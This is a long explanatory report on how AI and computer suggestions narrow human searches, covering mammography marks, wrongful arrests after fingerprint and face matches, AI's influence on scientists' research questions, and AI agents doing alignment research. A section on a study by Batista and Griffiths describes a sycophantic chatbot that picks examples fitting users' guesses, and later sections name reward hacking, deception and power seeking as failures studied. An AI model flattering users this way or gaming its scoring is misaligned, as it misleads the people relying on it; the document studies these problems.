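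It is harder to predict whether the gains from computer marks outweigh the losses when targets are rare. People miss more targets, marked or not, when targets are rare, and Drew and colleagues found that the additional tendency to miss unmarked ones grew too. Half of the women in the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues had cancer, as did two-thirds of those in the study by Taib and colleagues. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe estimates that about 0.4% of cases in North American screening have cancer, and calculates that even an AI that removed half of the cases would raise this only to 0.8%. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much computer marks cause readers to miss in a clinic. MASAI is the best evidence that these misses needn't outweigh the gains, because fewer than 1% of its participants had a cancer that screening could have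 found.

The number of suggestions probably also matters. A doctor shown a single suggested category has one idea to accept or reject, whereas a doctor shown 17 diagnoses in random order can't tell from the list which is right and still has to gather evidence and choose. A longer list is also more likely to include the answer. No study here compared long and short lists on the same cases, and the GPs' list had the advantage of always including the correct diagnosis.

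More suggestions take more time to check. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. They recommend setting the AI to miss fewer cancers without adding marks. But lowering any given model's threshold to catch more cancers also makes it mark more healthy tissue, so a clinic needs a better model to achieve both.

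## Police investigations that began with a computer match

An early lead in a police investigation affects which witnesses detectives question and which evidence they collect. An investigation can last for months, and by the time anyone doubts the lead, much of the case file may exist only because of it. A misleading mark on a mammogram has little time to affect anything else, because a radiologist spends about half a minute on the image.

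Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, explain that once investigators settle on a suspect, they look for evidence that would help convict that person. They treat evidence that fits the case against the suspect as important and reliable, and find reasons to dismiss evidence that doesn't. Other suspects get less attention, so investigators find little new evidence against them, and the first suspect comes to look like the only plausible one.

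Ordinary habits of thought and pressure to solve the crime both contribute to tunnel vision. Findley and Scott add that the legal system sometimes demands or teaches it. For example, appeal judges may uphold a conviction despite a legal error at trial if they think the other evidence was strong enough, and they assess that evidence knowing that a jury has already convicted.

Detectives can't pursue every possibility for ever, so settling on a suspect isn't a mistake in itself. Innocence Canada's *Tunnel Vision* quotes a Canadian public inquiry that defined tunnel vision as an "overly narrow" focus on one theory that "unreasonably" colours how people evaluate information and respond to it. It is much easier to judge that a focus was too narrow or its influence unreasonable once the theory has turned out to be wrong.

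### An odd neighbour

The inquiry was the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, led by the retired appeal judge Fred Kaufman. Nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared from her home in Ontario on October 3, 1984, and her remains were found 55 km away that December. Morin was her next-door neighbour. According to Innocence Canada's *Guy Paul Morin*, he came under suspicion after people labelled him "odd", and police arrested him in April 1985. A jury acquitted him, but the courts ordered a new trial, and a second jury convicted him in 1992. The evidence against him included questionable hair and fibre comparisons and unreliable testimony from jail informants. DNA tests cleared him in 1995.

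Suspicion of Morin affected even the timing evidence. His time card showed he left work at 3:32 p.m., and the drive home took about 40 minutes. Christine's mother and brother first told police they had come home at about 4:10 to find her gone, which left Morin almost no opportunity to take her. After he became a suspect, detectives questioned them again, and they gave a later time.

Guy Paul Morin said he had gone shopping after work, come home with groceries, taken a nap and worked on the house, and his parents supported this. According to *The Durham Investigation and the Prosecution*, by the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, the prosecution's lawyers blamed the conviction partly on his failure to establish a credible alibi, while Morin's lawyers argued that the prosecution had turned innocent conversations, and evidence in his favour, into evidence of guilt.

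According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Morin Inquiry Report*, Kaufman found that a "staggering" tunnel vision about Morin's guilt had led to serious errors of judgement. He believed that no prosecutor or police officer had meant to convict an innocent person. The tunnel vision also took up time the police could have spent on other suspects. After Morin's acquittal, a new task force interviewed more than 300 of them and disbanded without solving the case. In 2020, police used DNA to identify the man they believe killed Christine. He had known the Jessop family and was dead by then.

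Morin became a suspect because of his reputation as an oddity, not because a computer suggested him. Nobody would have called that reputation strong evidence, but a match from a fingerprint database looks much more convincing.

### The fourth candidate on the list

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a photograph of it through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes what the FBI did with the photograph.

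An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven points on the print where a ridge ends or splits in two. A computer compared their arrangement with the prints of more than 47 million people and returned lists of up to 20 candidates from each database. Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list was a match and, following normal practice, stopped comparing the print with the others on that list. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed with him. The candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager on a charge that a court later dismissed.

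The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database, so Green could not have found him by checking the remaining candidates on the lists. The computer had returned the closest prints it had, as it was designed to do. Ten points on Mayfield's finger lay in nearly the same arrangement as ten on Daoud's. Earlier reports of similar prints from different people had described at most eight or nine such points.

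The rest of the apparent match came from reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. After seeing it, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven points he had already marked. Four of those five had been correct before he changed them. He also found five more points, in blurred or ambiguous parts of the Madrid print, that corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. This brought his total to 15. The Inspector General concluded that Green had read these details into the Madrid print because he had seen them in Mayfield's. The review recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's, which is also a step in a procedure called sequential unmasking.

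The examiners also had to explain away differences. The whole upper left of the print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger, so they attributed it to a separate touch, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap. The unit chief said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two colleagues who looked informally noticed differences too, but neither had time for a full comparison.

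The FBI then put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was born in Egypt and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that linked him to the bombings and no sign of recent travel abroad. They told the court that he might have used a false name, rather than treating the lack of travel records as evidence in his favour.

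On April 13, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. The examiners hadn't known Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but they knew it by April 15. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have taken a more sceptical second look if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

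The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed expert agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it was Daoud's. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, and the FBI apologised to him and his family.

Four experienced examiners had now reached the same wrong conclusion, three of them knowing that someone else had already reached it. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that this knowledge had swayed the second examiner, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, had agreed. But the expert had also known the FBI's conclusion before he began, and he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" as he found more similarities.

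The causes of the error are still disputed. Several outside specialists the FBI consulted blamed overconfidence in the computer. The Inspector General disagreed, because Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and because the computer had given him a list rather than one name. On that view, automation bias played little part, and the search did harm mainly by showing an unusually misleading print to people who would never otherwise have seen it.

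### Lookalikes in a large database

An illustrative calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that a smudged print resembles the finger of only one unrelated person in 100 million closely enough to mislead an examiner. If p is that probability and the police compare the print with N unrelated people, the chance of meeting at least one such lookalike is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| People compared | Chance of at least one misleading lookalike |
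|---|---|
| 10 suspects whom detectives found by other means | 0.00001% |
| 1 million people | 1% |
| 47 million people | 37.5% |

The print is equally distinctive in every row. A person checking 47 million records by hand would almost certainly give up before reaching the lookalike print, but a computer can place it among the top 20 results in a single search. A matching print adds to the reasons for suspicion when detectives already suspect someone, but after a database search it may be the only reason they have.

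A larger database is also more likely to contain the person who left the print, so the calculation isn't an argument for small databases. The danger is greatest when that person isn't in the database, as Daoud wasn't, because even the best candidate is then the wrong person.

Real lookalikes must be much rarer than in this example, or examiners must be much better at rejecting them. An FBI unit chief testified in 2002 that the laboratory made an erroneous identification about once every 11 years. But his figure could include only errors that somebody had noticed, and the FBI might never have noticed its misidentification of Mayfield if Spanish police hadn't kept looking.

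Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 erroneous identifications. All but one began with a computer search. That fits the calculation, but it doesn't show how much riskier computer searches are, because nobody reported what share of all identifications began that way.

### Moving the true match down the list

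Computer-made lists are usually ordered by similarity, and that order can affect examiners' decisions too. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, each requiring 15 comparisons. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom.

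The true match's position in the computer's list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, they were more likely to have chosen someone near the top, sometimes even when the true match was further down the same list. Position had the strongest effect when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The computer's similarity scores did not affect their decisions.

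It normally makes sense to look hardest at the top of the list, because most true matches appear there. Dror and Wertheim deliberately removed this link between rank and true matches, so their results show how examiners respond when the ranking is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. A practice like the FBI's, in which the examiner stops at the first convincing candidate, would probably make a bad ranking more harmful, because an examiner who accepts a lookalike in second place never fairly compares the true match in twelfth.

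### Arrests after a face match

Facial recognition gives police a similar list. An officer uploads a picture, often a still from a security camera, and the software returns the photos in a database that look most like the person pictured. Somebody then has to decide whether any of them shows the same person.

People are bad at picking the right person from a list of similar faces selected by software. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), a researcher's article published by UNSW, describes a 2015 study in which the average person made errors on half of these decisions and chose the wrong person 40% of the time. In a later study, combining the answers of one trained examiner with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the researchers' test. But that study combined two separate judgements, whereas an officer reviewing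 a list chooses among faces that the software has already selected for their resemblance.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined what police do after a facial recognition match. Forty departments shared records of arrests that facial recognition led to, and 23 of them gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to confirm the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". The 23 departments may not be typical, since they were the ones with usable records.

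The Post also examined eight known wrongful arrests, all of which ended with the case being dismissed. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, gives its count of the routine steps that police skipped:

| What police failed to do | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Check the suspect's alibi | 6 |
| Collect key pieces of evidence | 5 |
| Take account of the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
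| Take account of evidence that contradicted the match | 2 |

Christopher Gatlin's case shows how pursuing a weak lead can produce evidence that supports it. Two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Detectives studied videos and visited homeless shelters for months without finding a suspect. They then used facial recognition software to search more than 250,000 mug shots for a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and surgical mask. Gatlin was one of several people the software returned.

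Officers showed the guard six photographs. He first pointed to another man, but a detective encouraged him to think again and picture the two men wearing a stocking cap. He then chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence in the complaint police filed six days later. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge eventually ruled the identification inadmissible, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

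Even a fair line-up would have been weak confirmation. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that the software may pick someone who looks so much like the offender that many people couldn't tell them apart. The witness and the software are then responding to the same resemblance.

Detectives had no better lead in Gatlin's case, so the match probably did not distract them from one. The arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey is a much clearer example of narrowing. DNA and fingerprints from the scene of a 2019 robbery pointed to another potential suspect, but police arrested Parks because of a face match. The Post found no sign that anyone ever charged the other man.

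Some of these arrests would have happened even with better software. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami after the software correctly identified him in a bank's surveillance video. He had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque the same day somebody else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. According to his lawyer, police never checked the transaction's time stamp or Vernau's bank accounts.

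Vernau is white, and the other seven are Black. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. Lazzaro also points to a 2020 ACLU study that found that Black people are more likely to be in mug-shot databases, because police arrest them more often for minor crimes. The software can only suggest people in the database, so this also makes Black people more likely to become false leads.

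US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after a false facial recognition match, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*). ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026) covers a similar suit in Florida. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) covers one in Nevada that also raises questions about relying on private security systems. Courts have not yet decided these claims.

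### The police reply and the missing error rate

Police departments generally say a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm. St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to find independent evidence, and Michigan's state police said they rely on investigators to corroborate the matches they supply. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor for Florence, Kentucky, said officers should be free to use "common sense and available methods".

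Police also credit the software with solving difficult cases. They used it to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, an investigation that has led to more than 1,200 convictions. The software widened the search by giving federal agents names to investigate. The agents also gathered phone location data, social media posts and much other evidence, so they did not have to rely on resemblance alone.

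Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes from the Post's findings that the fault lies with the police. Vernau's arrest supports this, since the software identified him correctly. But a tool that gives tired or hurried detectives a plausible name can make poor police work more likely, even if its makers tell everyone to check the result. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that warnings don't solve the problem because the further steps police take can make an unreliable match worse. The line-up in Gatlin's case made an unreliable match worse in this way.

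Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued, alleging that Florence's own policy treats a match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling gives police a stronger reason to look for other evidence, but they could still look only for evidence against the person matched.

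These cases can't show how often a face match leads police to the wrong person. The ACLU of Georgia lists at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. That would be a rate of 1.4% if 1,000 arrests had begun with a match and 0.014% if 100,000 had, but nobody knows the real total. Few departments record their use of the software, and only seven states explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose it. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, since some people may plead guilty or never learn that a match led police to them. Laboratory tests with clear photographs can't establish the rate either, because police often use blurred images and choose from a list of possible matches.

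Investigations without the software also go wrong. Mistaken witness identification has contributed to 986 exonerations in the United States since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. To find out whether a computer match narrows an investigation, researchers would have to compare similar cases with and without a match and count how many other suspects the detectives seriously considered. They can't do this when police files record only that a suspect "has been identified", as the complaint against Gatlin did.

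## AI suggestions and the choice of research questions

Police files rarely show which other suspects detectives considered. Scientists publish much of what they work on, so it is easier to see whether AI changes which questions they choose to study, at least when the work leads to a paper.

### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to classify whether a paper's research had used AI, based on its title and abstract. The model's classifications largely agreed with those of human experts on a sample of 1,320 papers. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

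Most of this AI was not used for advice. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. A biologist who trains a neural network to recognise cells in microscope images counts as an AI user, although the network never suggests what to study next. Chatbots became widely available only near the end of the period, and Hao and colleagues describe their results for those years as preliminary. A scientist who got an idea from a chatbot but didn't mention it in the title or abstract would not have counted as an AI user.

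Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of that gap may come from counting anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, because people who publish more have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 would have about a 31% chance. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this objection.

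To measure the spread of topics, they used a model that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions and places papers on similar subjects close together. They took 1,000 random AI papers from a discipline, found their centre and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

spread = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the centre. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure depends on one unusual paper in each sample, but a second measure supports the result, as AI papers were also less evenly distributed across topics.

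The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes AI as "a narrowing force" for science as a whole, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Papers that share a group of methods are probably more alike than other papers, and terms such as "neural network" may make AI papers appear more similar even when their subjects differ. Fewer than 1% of papers over the whole period used AI, so AI papers could have clustered around a few topics while other papers covered as wide a range as before.

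The study also does not show that individual breadth rose while collective breadth fell, because a scientist can publish three times as many papers on a single topic.

Hao and colleagues also found that later papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a non-AI paper, but cited each other 22% less often. The researchers interpret this as many people working on the same popular topics without engaging with one another. It could also be because AI papers often describe useful tools. A chemist and a heart specialist who both cite a method for analysing images have little reason to cite each other, and their work would be far apart.

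### Moving to the data

The study's best explanation for the clustering is the availability of data. The amount of AI research on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, its impact or whether funders favoured it.

AI papers could cluster around certain topics without anyone changing what they study. Suppose geologists who study earthquakes have millions of recordings and adopt AI, while colleagues who study the origin of the Earth's crust have little data and don't. AI papers in geology would then cluster around earthquakes. Research would have narrowed only if some geologists gave up studying the crust because AI had made earthquakes easier to study. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

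If geologists did switch, they would have done so because the tool made some questions easier to answer, not because an AI suggested it. James Evans, one of the researchers, says in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that AI tools are "completing" fields much faster than they are generating new questions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make it easier to search close to what is already known while discouraging more distant searches, and concludes that theory alone can't settle the overall effect on creativity.

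### What scientists ask chatbots for

Scientists ask chatbots for research questions, and chatbots suggest them. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. Over half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing. But when exploring possible directions, scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. *Science at the Frontier* also reports that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

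So the leads tend to arrive early, when a scientist has the most options and a suggestion could affect years of work. But these academics had all joined a special ChatGPT plan, so they probably rely on it more than most scientists do. We also can't tell from their messages what they would have studied without it.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest. This resembles the way plentiful data draws researchers to a topic, but scientists may have given Claude the easy work so that they could spend more time on the hard problems.

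Some scientists do report a change in their research questions. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported more insights from other fields, but also "a tilt toward safer questions". Both could be true if AI introduces researchers to unfamiliar ideas and they then choose the ones most likely to produce a result.

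In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of survey respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A longer backlog may contain more varied ideas, but it makes the choice among them more important. A laboratory that can test 10 hypotheses a year can test half of a list of 20 but only 5% of a list of 200. If an AI ranks the 200, its ranking matters as much as the scores that select thirty transcripts for an overseer. The survey doesn't establish how scientists chose from their backlogs.

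An experiment that gave AI to some scientists and not others would provide much better evidence. A widely discussed 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers seemed to do this, but it can't provide that evidence. According to a note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT, where Toner-Rodgers did the work, has no confidence in the data or the findings.

### Looking for a hidden rule

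In a simpler task, researchers can choose the right answer and control what the AI suggests. Peter Wason devised the best-known task of this kind in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up" would typically try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted and become more confident. The rule was actually "increasing numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would have shown that the numbers didn't have to be even, but people rarely tried examples that their hypothesis ruled out.

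Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave a version of this task to 557 people. The rule was "all three numbers must be even", and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right. They then got another example from the chatbot and did the same again, for three rounds in all. Batista and Griffiths varied the chatbot's instructions:

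| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instructions except to be agreeable | 11.8% | – |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

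With no special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm whatever people already thought. Participants who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. More of them dropped out (16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples), but this can't explain the difference, because about 25% of the random group would have found the rule even if everyone missing from it had failed.

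The chatbot's examples were all true, since they followed the rule, but the way it selected them was a problem. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such selection can mislead even a perfectly logical person. In an illustration with invented figures, everyone who sees 2-4-6 considers the rule 80% likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" and 20% likely to be "any even numbers", and 80 of every 100 people name the narrower rule. One in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two.

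An agreeable chatbot shows those 80 people something like 8-10-12. That example is ten times as likely under the narrower rule as under the broader one, so they should now be about 98% sure of it:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.98

The chatbot shows the other 20 people random even numbers. On average, 18 of them see a set that rules out the narrower rule and become certain of the right one, while the other two see a set that goes up by two and become 98% sure of the wrong one. In total, 82 of the 100 people are now almost certain of the wrong rule, but the average belief in the right rule is still 20%, exactly what it was before anyone used the chatbot. If the chatbot had ignored people's hypotheses and shown everyone random even numbers, about 90 of the 100 would have seen a set that ruled out the narrower rule.

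The calculation assumes that people don't know how the chatbot picks its examples. Someone who did know would learn very little from 8-10-12.

Deliberately contradicting people worked only about half as well as random examples, which is surprising. This is possibly because a contradiction corrects one mistake at a time. If someone guesses "goes up by two", the set 2-8-14 refutes the guess but still suggests that the numbers must go up by equal steps. Random even numbers can rule out several false patterns at once.

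Leads built around each overseer's own ideas can keep a group's searches varied, but the experiment exposes a weakness in them. If the leads only illustrate what each person already suspects, they give nobody a reason to suspect anything else. The Scenario Generator in the auditing experiment produced leads of this kind, because it took its failure types from the tester.

Batista and Griffiths tested people in a five-minute game with nothing at stake. Their results show that some ways of choosing examples are much better than others. They don't show whether the chatbot was worse than no help, because no group worked without one. In Wason's task, people chose the examples themselves and often chose confirming ones.

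AI investigators make the same mistake. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played 1,200 rule-discovery games. The models that mostly tried examples fitting their current guess were much less likely to find the rule.

### Asking a second model

Overseers who worry that one AI model gives everyone the same ideas could ask a second model. How much this helps depends on how much the second model's ideas differ from the first's.

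Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models from several companies, 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training was similar.

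An average similarity of 0.71 between two models' answers is weak evidence that the models had the same idea. Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison, with answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because two product descriptions for a phone case share a subject and a style even if their ideas differ.

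Some real similarity remained. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of those that gave only one metaphor. At that second rate, two models giving one metaphor each would both choose the river 72% of the time, so the second model would usually add no new metaphor.

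Time drew some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so that figure is probably near the worst case. Neither study collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also say "river" quite often. The studies also didn't ask models what might be wrong with an AI system, which is the kind of idea an overseer needs.

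Much of the variety that Schaeffer and colleagues found came from five models that often answered with several metaphors instead of one. Changing the prompt also increased variety. So asking one model for ten different hypotheses might add more than asking ten models for their best one. This needs testing, since the tenth hypothesis may be different only because it is poor.

### AI agents that research alignment

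AI agents now do some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their developers record every idea the agents try, so it is easy to see whether the agents converge on similar ideas.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents study how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. In one team, all nine agents started with the same instructions, while in the other, each agent also got its own vague direction. For example, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, one agent was to use tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training data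 more weight.

Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The team with identical instructions quickly concentrated on a few families, such as having a model learn from its own answers. The team with different starting directions stayed spread out, improved faster and achieved a better final result. Its best method recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

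There was only one team of each kind, so chance may have affected the size of the difference. The forum may also have contributed to the convergence by letting agents copy whatever was working. But when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, too many of the ideas again came from the same few families. Extra rounds of generating, checking and debating ideas helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

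In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten better-known problems, including deception and sycophancy, to teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Each team began with a shared survey of published research. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. On seven of the ten problems, at least 88% of the proposals used the same basic type of training. For sycophancy, 98% did, and nearly all of those methods followed an approach from one 2023 paper.

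Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. The shared survey gave every agent the same starting point, but it also seems to have made them better at the task. In a test on sycophancy, the best method closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when the agents had the survey, and 20.7% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

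The amount of convergence depends on how the methods are categorized. Every method proposed for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, used the same type of training. But when Chen and colleagues grouped the methods into finer categories drawn from the literature, reward hacking was one of only three problems on which the agents kept exploring different approaches until the end.

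Unlike Wen and colleagues, they found no link between how varied a team's ideas were and how well it did. Giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers didn't improve the results either. The type of problem may explain the disagreement. If a standard method already works well, agents can make progress by refining it, and variety helps little. On a less settled problem, a team that follows the obvious approach may get stuck. Overseers looking for an unknown fault are usually closer to working on a less settled problem.

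### New ideas and the questions people set

Codreanu and colleagues mention Messeri and Crockett's 2024 warning that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". Scientists would believe they understood more than they did, and would not notice some methods and questions crowding out others. Messeri and Crockett call the result a scientific monoculture. Chen and colleagues independently use nearly the same term, "method monoculture", for what their agents produced.

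AI can also propose things that people would not have tried. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, and a few of the ideas struck them as "alien". Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate how novel each winning method was, on a scale that they also applied to ideas from human researchers:

| Average or winning novelty score | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
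|---|---|---|
| Human researchers' ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method when the judge rejected familiar ideas | 64 | 66 |

Without the filter, the agents' winning methods were about as novel as the human ideas. With it, they were much more novel and scored at least as well on the tests the agents were optimising for. In separate audits with Petri, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can move away from their usual ideas when forced to. However, the judge was also an AI and may miss a familiar idea in new wording.

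A method can be new to the field even if every other agent proposes it too. Novelty scores rate ideas one at a time, so they are poor evidence against a monoculture. To test Messeri and Crockett's warning, researchers would have to compare how varied a group's questions are with and without AI suggestions.

There is very little such evidence about people who work on alignment. The human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, though the agents could try about 150 methods per problem and the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result. The researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up a proposal, but the idea had to be their own. This rule made them a useful comparison for the agents, but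 it also means the study can't show how AI suggestions would have changed their ideas.

People still chose the problems in both alignment studies, and they chose ones that could be scored automatically. Chen and colleagues point out that if a failure has no benchmark, because it is new or rare or was too minor to matter in earlier models, their agents would have nothing to optimise. If agents make research on measurable failures much cheaper, alignment researchers may move towards those failures for the same reason that other scientists may move towards plentiful data. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, so that people can build tests for them. The model would learn from the failures of earlier generations, and its forecasts would also be AI-suggested leads.

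## Procedures meant to keep the search wide

Researchers made AI agents propose less familiar ideas by having a judge reject the familiar ones. Human overseers need other procedures. An organisation can decide when overseers see leads, what information comes with them and how much work it takes to accept one. It can also have people read material that no lead points to. Most tests of these procedures counted how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, so they are better evidence of how well people judge suggestions than of how widely they search.

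### Searching before the leads appear

An independent first pass should help because overseers use their own knowledge before a list can get in its way.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags along with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the flags and could then revise them.

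| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Agreement between radiologists (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

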